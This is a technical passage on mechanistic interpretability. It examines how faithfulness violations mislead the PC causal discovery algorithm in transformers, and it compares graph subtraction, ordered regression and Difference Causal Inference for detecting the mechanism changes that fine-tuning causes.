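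The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In eleven of twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the score correlated positively with measured repair, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant unit to any method that measures each unit separately in the intact model. In their construction, the strength of the output signal is

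q + (1 − q)b,

where b is the backup's activation and q is 1 while the primary circuit works and 0 after its removal. While q = 1, changing b does nothing.

For PC, this would violate adjacency-faithfulness exactly, even without cancelling paths. The backup has an edge to the output, which setting q to 0 would reveal, but the two are independent on all prompts where the primary circuit works. The violation doesn't require finely tuned weights, only a set of prompts on which the primary circuit never fails. Suppose instead that the primary circuit failed on a random 1% of prompts, that b varied independently around zero with variance 1, and that the output had its own noise of variance 1. The correlation between b and the output would be about 0.01, which PC would usually miss with 10,000 samples and almost always detect with a million.

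The documented backups already contribute to the answer before any ablation, and their contribution grows step by step as more name movers are ablated, so they are not perfectly dormant. Perfect dormancy has been proven possible, but nobody has yet shown it in a trained language model.

### Causes that interventions miss

Redundancy can mislead experimenters as well as the PC algorithm. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses *overdetermination*, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time will conclude that none matters. Oskin found signs of this in language models by searching twice, from different starting points, for a small set of components that could produce a prediction on its own. The two searches often found different sets, and in a fifth of cases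 the sets had no components in common.

An independence test can still detect a cause when the effect is overdetermined. Suppose Z fires whenever A or B fires, and A and B each fire independently on half of the prompts. Removing A has no effect on a prompt where both fire, but A and Z have a correlation of 0.58 across all the prompts, so PC keeps the edge between them. PC fails if A and B always fire together, because each then adds no information about Z once the other is known, and both edges disappear as in the noiseless chain. Mueller's argument is a good reason to ablate components in combination, but it is not evidence that networks violate faithfulness.

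Mueller's second problem, which is more relevant here, is that C can depend causally on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. The dog-bite example is one such case, and it violates orientation-faithfulness. According to Mueller, Joseph Halpern showed that C does depend on A if A can produce every value of B and B lies on every path from A to C. Mueller argues that neurons and attention heads rarely meet these conditions, since many units feed into each one and many paths bypass it.

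That removes a guarantee, but it does not show that such chains break. Mueller's case study concerns a feature in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists. An earlier circuit analysis kept only units with a marked effect on the output, and it showed no inputs to this feature. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, he found a chain of number and sequence detectors. Their effects on the output had been too small to pass the threshold, but not necessarily zero. The problem also matters less in a transformer, because it causes PC to make errors only in the directions of the arrows, which are already known from the order of computation.

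### Does training favour cancellation?

The argument that cancellation is improbable holds only if nothing pushes the weights towards it. Training might, much as a thermostat pushes effects to cancel in the self-regulating systems that Zhang and Spirtes mention.

Suppose an early unit X affects a later unit Z directly with strength c, and also through Y with strength ab. If the training loss is lowest when X has no net effect on Z, it contains a term proportional to (c + ab)². Gradient descent reduces that term by moving b towards −c/a, where the two paths cancel exactly. An optimiser moves towards this cancellation from almost any starting point, even though random weights would almost never produce it.

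Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, keeps the paths from cancelling exactly. With a loss of (c + ab)² + μb², and a and c held fixed, the best value of b leaves a net effect, c + ab, of cμ/(a² + μ). If a = 1 and μ = 0.01, that is about 1% of c. This kind of training would produce near violations of faithfulness more readily than exact ones.

Such erasure may be especially useful in transformers, because whatever an early unit adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer writes its opposite. Once one layer erases stale information, later units no longer have to ignore it. Patrawala and colleagues provide some support for this with OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. They found no consistent opposition between adjacent layers 5% of the way through training, but it had appeared by 21% and then strengthened, despite weight decay. They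 found none in the GPT-2 or Phi families, so training does not always produce it. GPT-2 Small does have counterweights, however, which suggests that opposition between particular heads is separate from opposition between whole layers.

The thermostat comparison is limited because a thermostat keeps correcting until the temperature is right, whereas a forward pass runs once and a counterweight with a fixed slope removes a fixed share of the signal. More importantly, the argument applies only to information that the network performs best by discarding. The known counterweights oppose signals that the network uses, such as whether a statement is true. The best net effect of those signals is not zero, and training may have adjusted it to the right size.

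### How often networks violate faithfulness

The claim that trained networks often violate faithfulness is much better supported for some kinds of violation than for others.

| Kind of violation | Support |
|---|---|
| One unit determines another | Strong, since it follows from the architecture, though it depends on which units the analyst records |
| Opposing paths weaken a dependence | Strong for the opposing paths, but no measurement of how often they push a correlation below PC's cut-off |
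| Opposing paths cancel exactly | None so far; the closest evidence is the near-complete reversal between adjacent layers |
| A connection has no effect on the chosen prompts | Proven possible, but the documented backups are partly active |
| Dependence fails to carry along a chain | One case study, which shows small effects rather than absent ones |

A fairly small experiment could fill the gap in the second row. An experimenter would change one unit by hand, hold every other route fixed, measure the direct effect on a later unit, and then check whether the two units correlate across ordinary prompts. The share of pairs with a sizeable direct effect but a correlation below the cut-off, which none of these studies reports, would show how often PC loses a real edge at its first level.

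## Subtracting one PC graph from another

The most direct way to use PC on a fine-tuned model is to run it on both checkpoints and list the edges that differ. Assaad calls this the simplest approach to building a difference graph. It has four steps:

1. Choose units that exist in both checkpoints.
2. Run the same prompts through both checkpoints and record every unit's activation.
3. Run PC-stable on each recording, with the same number of samples, the same significance level and the same ordering of the units.
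4. List the edges that appear in only one skeleton and the arrowheads that appear in only one graph.

Wang, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Estimation of Differences in Causal Graphs*, object that this procedure finds edges that appear or disappear but misses edges whose strength changes. Their own method, which tests for changes directly, did better than this procedure in their simulations. The objection matters a great deal for fine-tuning, because an update that adds a little to nearly every weight matrix should mostly change the size of existing effects. Assaad remarks that two causal systems often differ in the size of their effects rather than in which effects exist.

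### Matching the units

Neurons and attention heads can be matched by position across the two models, but a neuron may no longer have the same role after fine-tuning. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) decoded each neuron in one set of Llama 3.1 8B's MLP neurons into the token it promotes most. The top token was the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions for 75.4% of neurons. The other quarter may not have changed roles, since two tokens with close scores can swap places after a tiny update. *H-Neurons* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring one minus the cosine similarity between a neuron's weights before and after tuning, separately for its input and output weights.

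Over long training, neurons' roles can change substantially while the model's behaviour stays the same. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed 169 pieces of Python grammar, such as the keyword "for", through the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B. At every checkpoint, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most to each piece. Sixteen of the 169 pieces determine the next token, and the model's loss on those tokens levelled off within the first 4% of training. But the sets of neurons kept changing until training ended. Only 14% of the neurons in a set when the loss levelled off were still in it at the end, and removing the earlier set at that point did not clearly do more damage than removing a random one.

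Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pretraining, so matching neurons by position should work better than these figures suggest. The matching is still valid when a neuron drifts into a new role, because its mechanism has changed and a good method should report that. But some of the reported changes may not affect the model's behavior.

Learned features have no fixed positions, so an analyst with two dictionaries has to pair features by how closely their directions agree. Many have no partner even when both dictionaries come from the same checkpoint. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as the same if the cosine between them was at least 0.7, which allows angles up to about 45 degrees. On average, about 75% of the features in one dictionary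 reappeared in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a much larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds. An analyst who trained one dictionary per checkpoint would therefore see many features appear and disappear even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that don't reappear are generally active less often than the stable ones and contribute little to reconstructing the activations. They also span roughly the same subspace in every dictionary, so an analyst could treat that subspace as a single vector-valued unit.

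Another solution is to use one dictionary for both models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the base model's dictionary, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. Every feature then has the same index and direction in both models, but the dictionary has no entry for a direction that only the fine-tuned model uses. Crosscoders avoid that gap by learning a shared dictionary from both checkpoints.

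### Three small fine-tunes

Subtraction can fail even when the units are perfectly matched and there are no test errors. In this example, the network computes three units in the order X₁, X₂, X₃, each with independent noise of variance 1. The table shows three ways that fine-tuning might change the effects between them.

| Fine-tune | Effects before (X₁→X₂, X₁→X₃, X₂→X₃) | Effects after | PC on the base | PC on the tuned model | What subtraction lists |
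|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.5, 0, 0.8 | all three edges, no arrowheads | X₁–X₂–X₃ | X₁–X₃ lost |
| Halving | 0.5, 0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0, 0.4 | X₁–X₂–X₃ | X₁–X₂–X₃ | nothing |
| Masking | 0.5, 0, 0.8 | 0.5, −0.4, 0.8 | X₁–X₂–X₃ | X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ | new arrowheads on X₁–X₂ and X₂–X₃ |

Subtracting the graphs correctly shows that tuning removed the edge between X₁ and X₃. In the base model, every pair of variables stays dependent whatever PC conditions on, with a smallest partial correlation of 0.18, so PC keeps every edge. After tuning, X₁ and X₃ still correlate at 0.30 through X₂, but they are independent given X₂, so PC deletes their edge.

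Subtraction misses the halving completely, even though the change is large. The correlation between X₂ and X₃ falls from 0.67 to 0.41, a drop that is clearly detectable with 10,000 samples. Both values are far above the cut-off of 0.026, so PC keeps the edge in both graphs. More data wouldn't help, because it would only lower the cut-off. The edge would disappear only if its coefficient fell by about 97%, from 0.8 to 0.026.

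Before that point, PC would probably make a different mistake. When the X₂ → X₃ coefficient is small, the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is about half of it. Once the coefficient drops below about 0.05, PC will usually find X₁ and X₃ independent at level 0, store the empty set as their separating set and make X₂ a collider. Subtraction would then list new arrowheads on both edges, even though X₁–X₂ has not changed.

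Recording a partial correlation for each edge and subtracting those would catch the halving, but it would also flag the edge between X₁ and X₂, where the effect is the same as before. The partial correlation of X₂ and X₃ given X₁ falls from 0.62 to 0.37, while that of X₁ and X₂ given X₃ rises from 0.35 to 0.42. *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting* makes the same point with two independent causes, Y = aX + bZ + noise. The correlation between X and Y depends on b as well as a. If X, Z and the noise each have variance 1 and a = 1, raising b from 1 to 2 lowers that correlation from 0.58 to 0.41. The coefficient from regressing Y on X stays at 1, which is why methods that test directly for change compare regression coefficients.

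In the masking case, fine-tuning produces the cancelling triangle from earlier, in which the direct effect of −0.4 exactly offsets the path through X₂. PC misses the new edge and puts arrowheads on the two edges that did not change. The arrowheads are a sign that something happened near X₂, but they are on the wrong edges. If the analyst ignores arrowheads and compares only the skeletons, the subtraction shows no difference.

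### Errors from two graphs

With real data, each graph also contains its own errors. If a pair of units has not changed, a mistake about it in either graph looks like a change. *Joint Estimation of Sparse Networks with application to Paired Gene Expression data* (2016) notes that estimates of a difference between networks include the variability of both and tend to be much more uncertain than estimates of what the networks have in common.

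The problem is worst when few edges really changed. The 156 heads and MLP blocks of a twelve-layer transformer form 12,090 pairs. Suppose fine-tuning added or removed 50 edges, and PC independently gets 2% of pairs wrong in each graph. Subtracting the graphs would list about 470 false changes. Even if it found all 50 real ones, only about a tenth of the list would be correct.

Many of these errors would come from dependencies near the cut-off. In a single test with 10,000 samples at the 1% level, the estimate of an unchanged partial correlation of 0.026 is equally likely to fall above or below the cut-off in each graph, so the correlation looks like a change half the time. A partial correlation of 0.01 looks like a change in 11% of comparisons, and one of 0.04 in 14%. If trained networks contain many weak dependencies, as seems likely, these false changes could easily outnumber the real ones.

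These percentages assume that the two checkpoints are run on different prompts. Using the same prompts helps because quirks of the sample then shift both estimates in the same direction. If the two sampling errors correlated at 0.9, the test result for a partial correlation at the cut-off would differ between the checkpoints 14% of the time instead of 50%. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports that activation vectors remain highly aligned after tuning, which is encouraging. But a few very large coordinates can dominate that measure, so it is weak evidence about any particular pair of units.

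### How one deletion spreads

Errors also multiply within a graph. *A Fast PC Algorithm with Reversed-order Pruning and A Parallelization Strategy* (2021) describes how a mistake at an early stage of PC causes more mistakes later. If the early mistake is in only one of the two graphs, it and the later mistakes it causes all appear as changes after subtraction.

Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ all have edges to one another, and X₂ also begins a chain, X₂ → X₄ → X₅ → X₆. The correct PC output has six edges and no arrowheads. In the fine-tuned model, PC wrongly deletes X₁–X₃ at level 0 and stores the empty set as the pair's separating set, so it draws X₁ → X₂ ← X₃. Rule R1 then orients X₂ → X₄, X₄ → X₅ and X₅ → X₆ in turn. This one wrong deletion changes all six edges, removing one and adding arrowheads to the other five.

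Colombo and Maathuis also describe cases where two colliders require opposite arrows on the same edge. The software they examined keeps the arrow from whichever collider it processes last. One spurious collider in the fine-tuned model's graph could therefore reverse an arrow that PC had placed correctly in the base model's graph. Colombo and Maathuis propose marking such edges with arrowheads at both ends to show that the evidence conflicts.

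For a transformer, the simplest protection is to ignore arrowheads. But deleting one edge can also affect other edges in the skeleton, even when every test is correct. In the earlier network, X₁ and X₂ both feed X₃ and X₄, with coefficients of −0.4 from X₁ and 0.8 from X₂. Suppose fine-tuning weakens X₁ → X₂ from 0.7 to 0.5 and changes nothing else.

In the base model, PC finds the correct skeleton. In the fine-tuned model, the paths from X₁ cancel, so PC deletes X₁–X₃ and X₁–X₄ and, as before, keeps a false edge X₃–X₄. Subtracting the two graphs lists these three pairs, although none of their direct effects changed, and omits X₁–X₂, whose direct effect did change.

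### When shared violations cancel out

One argument for subtraction is that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so both checkpoints should violate faithfulness in the same places. PC would then make the same mistakes on both, and subtracting one graph from the other would remove them.

Subtraction often removes false edges. If two neurons share an unrecorded input, PC will draw an edge between them in both graphs, and subtraction will remove it as long as the correlation is well above the cut-off in both. Wang, Belyaeva and colleagues say that the guarantees for their direct method also extend to hidden variables, provided their effects and noise are the same in both systems. But fine-tuning may well change the unrecorded units too. If it strengthens a weak hidden input enough to push a correlation over the cut-off, the false edge appears in only one graph.

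Shared missing edges do more harm because they hide real differences, although they create no false ones. If an edge is missing from both graphs, subtracting one from the other can't show that it changed. Determinism is the most reliable cause of such missing edges, as with Y–Z in the chain where X determines Y.

A cancellation can also persist through fine-tuning. Suppose the base model already has the cancelling effects 0.5, −0.4 and 0.8, and fine-tuning makes X₃ half as sensitive to all its inputs. The effects on X₃ become −0.2 and 0.4, which still cancel, so PC returns the same wrong graph for both checkpoints, and subtracting the graphs reveals neither change. Direct methods face this problem too. *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting* has to assume that identical cancelling paths do not persist in both systems.

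Most cancellations would probably not remain exact after fine-tuning. The same work gives a four-variable example in which two paths cancel in one system but not quite in the other, so PC recovers one graph but not the other. A small change can be enough to break a cancellation. Suppose fine-tuning the same base model raises only X₂ → X₃, from 0.8 to 0.9. X₁ and X₃ now correlate at 0.037, which PC would detect about 87% of the time with 10,000 samples. When it does, it would keep X₁–X₃ in the fine-tuned graph, and subtraction would report a new edge even though the direct connection between the two units hasn't changed.

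### Comparing a checkpoint with itself

An analyst can estimate how many of the differences are noise by comparing two prompt samples from one checkpoint. The analyst randomly splits the texts into halves A and B, keeping all the tokens from a text in the same half, and runs PC on each half for each model. Any difference between the base model's graph on A and its graph on B must come from sampling, since the weights are the same. The analyst can then compare the base model's graph on A with the fine-tuned model's graph on B.

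Suppose two graphs of the base model differ at 400 edges, and the base and fine-tuned graphs differ at 430. Fine-tuning then accounts for a net excess of about 30 differences, but we cannot tell which ones from the counts alone. Repeating the split helps. An edge that differs between the models in 95 of 100 splits, but within either model in only three, is a much better candidate for a change caused by fine-tuning than an edge that differs in half the splits both between and within the models.

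Wilam used this kind of control in the study of drift by drawing two sets of prompts from the same design. At a single trained checkpoint, the neurons that responded most to one set overlapped by only 84% with those that responded most to the other. Wilam therefore treated 16% turnover as noise and counted only turnover above that level as change.

Graphs of connections may be less stable than lists of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeatedly extracted circuits from the same models after resampling the prompts. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the edges found in either one. If the circuits are the same size, each lacks about 28% of the other's edges. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) call this *resampling variance* in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, and found that rephrasing the prompts also changes the circuit. Both studies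 score edges by their influence on the model's output instead of using PC, but PC also has to apply a cut-off to a noisy estimate.

This affects how to read existing comparisons of fine-tuned models. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared circuits before and after fine-tuning and found that the added and deleted edges were concentrated in the middle layers, with little change in the early ones. A same-checkpoint control would show whether middle-layer edges also appear and disappear more often when only the prompts change.

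Unlike splitting the prompts, a *permutation test* keeps the advantage of showing both checkpoints the same ones. Under the method in *Joint Estimation of Sparse Networks*, the analyst would swap the two models' activations on each prompt with probability 1/2, then run PC on both shuffled datasets and count the differing edges. Repeating this many times shows how many differences arise when the checkpoint labels are random. Before swapping, the analyst needs to centre each checkpoint's activations separately. Otherwise, two unrelated units whose averages both shifted by 0.4 standard deviations would correlate at about 0.04 in the shuffled data, and PC would usually draw an edge between them.

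*Moderated Network Models* (2018) describes a related procedure, the Network Comparison Test, which tests each edge separately. It shuffles which group each data point belongs to, 1,000 times in that study, and compares the real change in an edge's strength with the changes in the shuffled data. PC graphs record only whether an edge is present, so the equivalent is to count how often that edge differs between the two graphs from each shuffle. A thousand shuffles require 2,000 runs of PC, two per shuffle. At the speeds Kalisch and Bühlmann reported for their mid-2000s desktop, that would take under an hour for 100 sparsely connected units and about five weeks for 1,000 more densely connected ones.

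These controls measure sampling error and cannot detect a mistake that PC makes every time. In the four-unit example, large samples would give the same two skeletons on almost every split, so the three wrongly listed edges would pass. An intervention would expose the error, because changing X₁ while holding X₂ fixed would move X₃ by the same amount in both checkpoints.

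## Testing for change when the order of computation is known

PC has trouble with faithfulness because it has to search for separating sets, and an analyst who knows the order of the units can skip the search. Uhler and colleagues make this point about the three-unit network in which X₁ feeds X₂ and both feed X₃. PC can go wrong if any of six correlations is zero by coincidence, but only three matter when the order is known: X₁ with X₂, X₁ with X₃ given X₂, and X₂ with X₃ given X₁. Each of these is zero exactly when the direct effect between the two units is zero, so paths that cancel can't hide an edge.

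A transformer computes its layers in a known order, so an analyst can estimate every direct effect in both checkpoints and test which ones changed, without building a causal graph of either.

### One regression per unit

For each unit Xⱼ, the analyst fits a linear regression on all the units that the network computes before it,

Xⱼ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βⱼ₋₁Xⱼ₋₁ + residual,

once with the base model's activations and once with the fine-tuned model's, and then subtracts the coefficients. If every unit is a linear function of earlier ones plus independent noise, each coefficient equals a direct effect. This is because the earlier units include all the direct causes of Xⱼ and nothing downstream of it.

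In the masking example, PC missed the added effect of −0.4 from X₁ to X₃. When X₃ is regressed on X₁ and X₂, the coefficient on X₁ changes from 0 in the base model to −0.4 in the fine-tuned model, while the coefficient on X₂ stays at 0.8. With 10,000 independent prompts per checkpoint, the change is about 25 times its standard error. Regression just as easily detects the halving from 0.8 to 0.4 that subtraction could not detect. In the four-unit example, subtraction listed three unchanged pairs and omitted the real change, X₁ → X₂, which is the only coefficient that differs under regression.

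The regression also estimates the size of each change, which a comparison of PC graphs does not. Fine-tuning probably changes nearly every effect slightly, so the analyst can choose the smallest change worth reporting and list the effects whose changes have confidence intervals entirely beyond that threshold.

This takes little computing. For the twelve-layer transformer with 156 heads and MLP blocks, at most 156 regressions per checkpoint would estimate all 11,298 possible links (again assuming that one number can summarise each block). Testing that many links at the 1% level would produce about 113 false changes if nothing had changed. To keep the chance of even one false change below 1%, the analyst could require a difference of about 4.9 standard errors. That is a change of about 0.07 for units like those in the examples, with 10,000 prompts per checkpoint.

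### What the regression still needs

An analyst who knows the order no longer needs to assume faithfulness, but still needs to record common causes. Suppose an unrecorded unit H feeds X with weight 1 and a later unit Y with weight 0.4, and that H and the noise in X each have variance 1. The regression of Y on X then overstates the direct effect by 0.2. If fine-tuning doubles the weight from H to Y, the error grows to 0.4, and the analyst sees a change of 0.2 in a connection that did not change. If fine-tuning leaves H and its effects alone, the errors before and after cancel in the subtraction only if the variance of X also stays the same. Tripling the variance of the noise in X, for example, would reduce the error after fine-tuning to 0.1.

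Recording more units can remedy this, but it also makes each predictor easier to predict from the others. The standard error of a coefficient is proportional to 1/√(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that predictor's variance that the other predictors explain. At an R² of 0.99, the standard error is ten times what it would be for an unrelated predictor, so the analyst needs a hundred times as many prompts for the same precision. At an R² of 1, when one earlier unit is an exact linear function of the others, the regression has no unique solution.

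With complete records, there may be little reason to run a regression on neurons. An early neuron writes to the residual stream along its output weights, and a later neuron reads the stream along its input weights. The early neuron's direct effect on the later neuron's weighted sum is the dot product of those two sets of weights, apart from a scaling factor that normalisation applies at each position. An analyst can compute this product in both checkpoints without running any prompts. Regression is more useful for units that lack such a formula, like attention heads, whose effects depend on where they attend.

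Linearity is the third requirement. Suppose a neuron computes Z = max(0, X), and X is normally distributed with variance 1. If X has a mean of 0, the regression of Z on X has a slope of 0.50. If fine-tuning raises the mean of X to 1 by changing something upstream, the slope rises to 0.84, even though the neuron still computes the same function. A linear coefficient is in effect an average slope over the inputs the prompts produce, so a change in the inputs can look like a change in the mechanism.

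More flexible regressions fit the function better but don't give the analyst one number to compare for each direct effect. In general, a direct effect depends on the values of the other variables. Assaad repeats Judea Pearl's example of a pill whose direct effect on thrombosis probably differs between pregnant and non-pregnant women. Because a direct effect is one number only in a linear model, *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting* uses only linear models, as do several of the other methods that test for change directly.

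### Difference Causal Inference

The best-known of these is Difference Causal Inference (DCI), which Wang, Belyaeva and colleagues developed as an alternative to subtracting one graph from another. They had genes in mind, where the two systems share an unknown causal order.

DCI assumes two linear models with Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes, and its target is the difference graph. The search has three stages:

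1. Start with an edge between every pair of variables, or with a shorter list of candidates. The shorter list comes from comparing the *precision matrices*, which are the inverses of the covariance matrices. An entry of a precision matrix is zero when two variables have no partial correlation given all the others.
2. For each pair of variables i and j, look for a set S of other variables such that the coefficient of i, in a regression of j on i and S, is the same in both models. If there is one, delete the edge. The same applies to regressions of i on j and S.
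3. For each remaining variable j, look for a set S such that regressing j on S leaves the same residual variance in both models. If there is one, draw arrows into j from its neighbours in S, and out of j to its other neighbours. Then orient any remaining edge whose direction follows from a chain of arrows.

In the second stage, an unchanged effect always passes at least one of the tests, because when S contains all the other parents of j in both models, the coefficient of i is its direct effect on j. The third stage uses the same idea. Regressing j on its parents leaves only j's own noise, so if that noise has the same variance in both models, the residual variance matches. If fine-tuning changes the noise in both variables joined by an edge, DCI may be unable to find the edge's direction.

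Both kinds of test use the F distribution. For coefficients, the statistic is essentially the squared difference between the two estimates divided by the sum of their squared standard errors. For residual variances, it is the ratio of the two variances.

DCI requires two assumptions, which Wang and colleagues describe as the equivalents of adjacency-faithfulness and orientation-faithfulness, but it does not require either model to be faithful to its graph.

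| | In PC | In DCI |
|---|---|---|
| For finding edges | If two variables have an edge, they are dependent given every set of other variables | If a direct effect changed, the regression coefficients differ between the models whatever else the regression includes, in both directions |
| For finding directions | In a triple without an edge between its ends, the ends are dependent given every set that wrongly includes or omits the middle variable | If the effect of i on j changed, the residual variance of j differs for every set that omits i, and that of i differs for every set that includes j; if a variable's own noise changed, its residual variance differs for every set |

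Neither version implies the other. In the masking example, the fine-tuned model is unfaithful, but DCI's assumptions still hold because the coefficient of X₁ changes whether or not the regression includes X₂. It changes from 0.4 to 0 without X₂ and from 0 to −0.4 with X₂. DCI therefore correctly keeps the edge between X₁ and X₃ and deletes the other two.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that DCI's assumptions are weaker than faithfulness in practice, as long as few variables change. Their example is a fully connected three-variable network where only the effect of X₁ on X₂ changed. Faithfulness fails there if the parameters satisfy any of 11 equations, while only four equations would violate DCI's assumptions. Parameters that nearly satisfy one of these equations also cause errors, so having fewer equations should mean fewer errors.

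### How DCI compares with separate PC runs

To test DCI, Wang and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random networks for each setting. The small networks had ten variables with an average of three neighbours each, and the researchers drew 1,000 or 10,000 samples from each network. To make the second network of a pair, they deleted each edge with probability 0.1 and added each missing edge with the same probability. They kept the strengths of the other edges the same to make the comparison with subtraction fair. DCI recovered the whole difference graph more often than either PC or GES, a method that searches for the graph with the best statistical score.

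PC did better at this task than GES, although GES is usually better at recovering a single graph. Wang and colleagues explain that PC gets fewer graphs exactly right, but its wrong graphs tend to be closer to the truth, so subtracting one from another can still give the right difference.

They also simulated networks of 100 variables with an average of ten neighbours and only 300 samples, changing 5% of the edges. DCI again did better than subtraction, but its lead shrank when they changed 10%. The shrinking matters more for fine-tuning than the lead itself, because an update to nearly every weight matrix changes far more than 10% of the effects, if only slightly. The simulations also met DCI's assumptions of linearity, independent noise and no hidden causes, none of which a transformer satisfies.

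The number of tests has the same weakness. It depends only on how many variables take part in a change, not on how dense the two networks are, which helps when two large networks differ in a few places. But it grows exponentially with the number of those variables. For 20 of them, Wang and colleagues' upper bound is about 100 million tests, compared with 190 when the order is known. They leave open whether DCI could shorten its list of tests as it goes, as PC does.

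*Direct Estimation of Difference Between Structural Equation Models in High Dimensions* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2019) proves that DCI can need this many tests even when the difference is simple. In the paper's example, every variable takes part in some change, but each has at most one changed effect coming in and one going out. The number of conditioning sets DCI has to try then doubles with each extra variable.

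### A change that DCI misses

DCI can miss a changed effect even when there are only three units. Suppose that X₁ affects X₂ with strength 0.5 and X₂ affects X₃ with strength 0.8, with no direct effect of X₁ on X₃. Fine-tuning then lowers the second effect to 0.4 and adds a direct effect of 0.2 from X₁ to X₃. The total effect of X₁ on X₃ is 0.4 both before fine-tuning (0.5 × 0.8) and after it (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4). A regression of X₃ on X₁ alone therefore gives 0.4 in both checkpoints, so DCI deletes the edge between X₁ and X₃, although the direct effect changed from 0 to 0.2.

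This violates DCI's assumption about edges, but both checkpoints are faithful to their graphs, so PC makes no mistakes on either. Subtracting the PC graphs finds the new edge X₁–X₃ but misses the weakened edge X₂–X₃, while DCI does the opposite. Ordered regression finds both edges. The next table compares the three methods on this *rerouting* example and the three earlier fine-tunes, assuming every test gives the right answer.

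| Fine-tune | Effects that changed | Subtracting PC graphs | DCI | Ordered regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | X₁ → X₃ | finds it | finds it | finds it |
| Halving | X₂ → X₃ | finds nothing | finds it | finds it |
| Masking | X₁ → X₃ | lists arrowheads on the two unchanged edges | finds it | finds it |
| Rerouting | X₁ → X₃ and X₂ → X₃ | finds X₁–X₃ only | finds X₂–X₃ only | finds both |

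Wang and colleagues include a similar counterexample. It requires two changes to offset each other exactly, which one might dismiss as a coincidence in genetics but less easily in fine-tuning. If the old total effect was useful, training would tend to preserve it while altering the route, and on most prompts one would expect small weight changes that leave the behaviour intact. Nobody seems to have measured how often fine-tuning produces such offsetting changes.

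The mistake occurs because DCI deletes an edge as soon as it finds one regression that did not change. It needs this rule because the right regression is not known in advance. Using only the regression without other variables would not work, since a change upstream can make an unchanged connection look different. *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting* identifies which paths can cause this. For example, suppose Y feeds both X and Z with weight 1, and the noise in X and Z has variance 1. Raising the variance of Y from 1 to 2 moves the regression coefficient of Z on X from 0.50 to 0.67, although neither effect of Y changed. Including Y in the regression removes the difference.

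The same work proposes LDiffPC, which replaces DCI's exhaustive search with one that tries small conditioning sets first, as PC does. *Root cause analysis via difference graph discovery from linear time-series data* (Ruer, Loranchet and colleagues, 2026) extends both methods to systems that change over time, such as a computer service before and during a failure. These systems resemble a transformer in that part of the order is known, because a later measurement cannot affect an earlier one. But the extended methods use the order only to direct the edges they find. They still search through conditioning sets and delete an edge after one match, so they would also miss a rerouted effect.

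For a transformer, it is better to use DCI's test without its search. The analyst compares the two coefficients for each pair of units only once, in the regression that includes every earlier unit.

### When there are more units than prompts

Ordered regression requires more prompts than predictors. That is easy to arrange for 156 heads and blocks, but a feature dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, and an analyst may have only a few hundred relevant prompts. Ghoshal and Honorio observe that when the order is known, the problem normally reduces to regressing each variable on its predecessors, but that this is not possible for dense networks when samples are scarce.

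Their algorithm never estimates either network. It estimates the difference between the two precision matrices directly, on the assumption that most entries of that difference are zero. It then uses the formula for a diagonal entry of a precision matrix,

Ωᵢᵢ = 1/σᵢ² + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ²/σⱼ²,

where bᵢⱼ is the direct effect of i on j, σⱼ² is the variance of the noise in j, and the sum runs over everything that i affects. If the noise variances are the same in both models and none of i's outgoing effects changed, the entry is the same too. Given an assumption similar to faithfulness, the converse also holds. The algorithm can therefore identify variables with no changed outgoing effects, place them last in the order, remove them, and repeat with what remains. A final step tests whether each candidate edge vanishes after removing variables downstream of it.

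The number of samples this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of variables and the square of the number of differences. Going from 100 variables to 10,000 would therefore only double the number of samples needed, if the number of differences stayed the same. Ghoshal and Honorio also prove that no method can avoid the logarithmic growth.

They compared their algorithm with DCI on small simulated networks, using 1,000 samples and ten repetitions for each network size. The F-score in the table combines the share of reported edges that are real with the share of real edges that were reported.

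| Variables | F-score of DCI | F-score of Ghoshal and Honorio's method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

DCI's low score at ten variables and recovery at fifteen suggest that ten repetitions are too few for a precise comparison. The simulations were also designed so that every non-zero difference between the precision matrices was at least 0.25, which suits a method that relies on those differences.

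The method assumes that the difference is sparse and that the noise has the same variance in both checkpoints. Both assumptions fit fine-tuning badly. In a transformer, the apparent noise comes from units that the analyst did not record, and fine-tuning changes those as well. Ordered regression does not need equal noise variance, so it is the safer choice whenever enough prompts are available, as they are for most questions about a language model.

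### Treating the checkpoint as a variable

Another way to look for changes is to pool the two recordings and add a variable C that is 0 for activations from the base model and 1 for those from the fine-tuned model. A unit whose mechanism is the same in both models is independent of C once its direct causes are known. If a unit still depends on C given its direct causes, its mechanism changed. In a causal graph of the pooled data, the change appears as an arrow from C to the unit.

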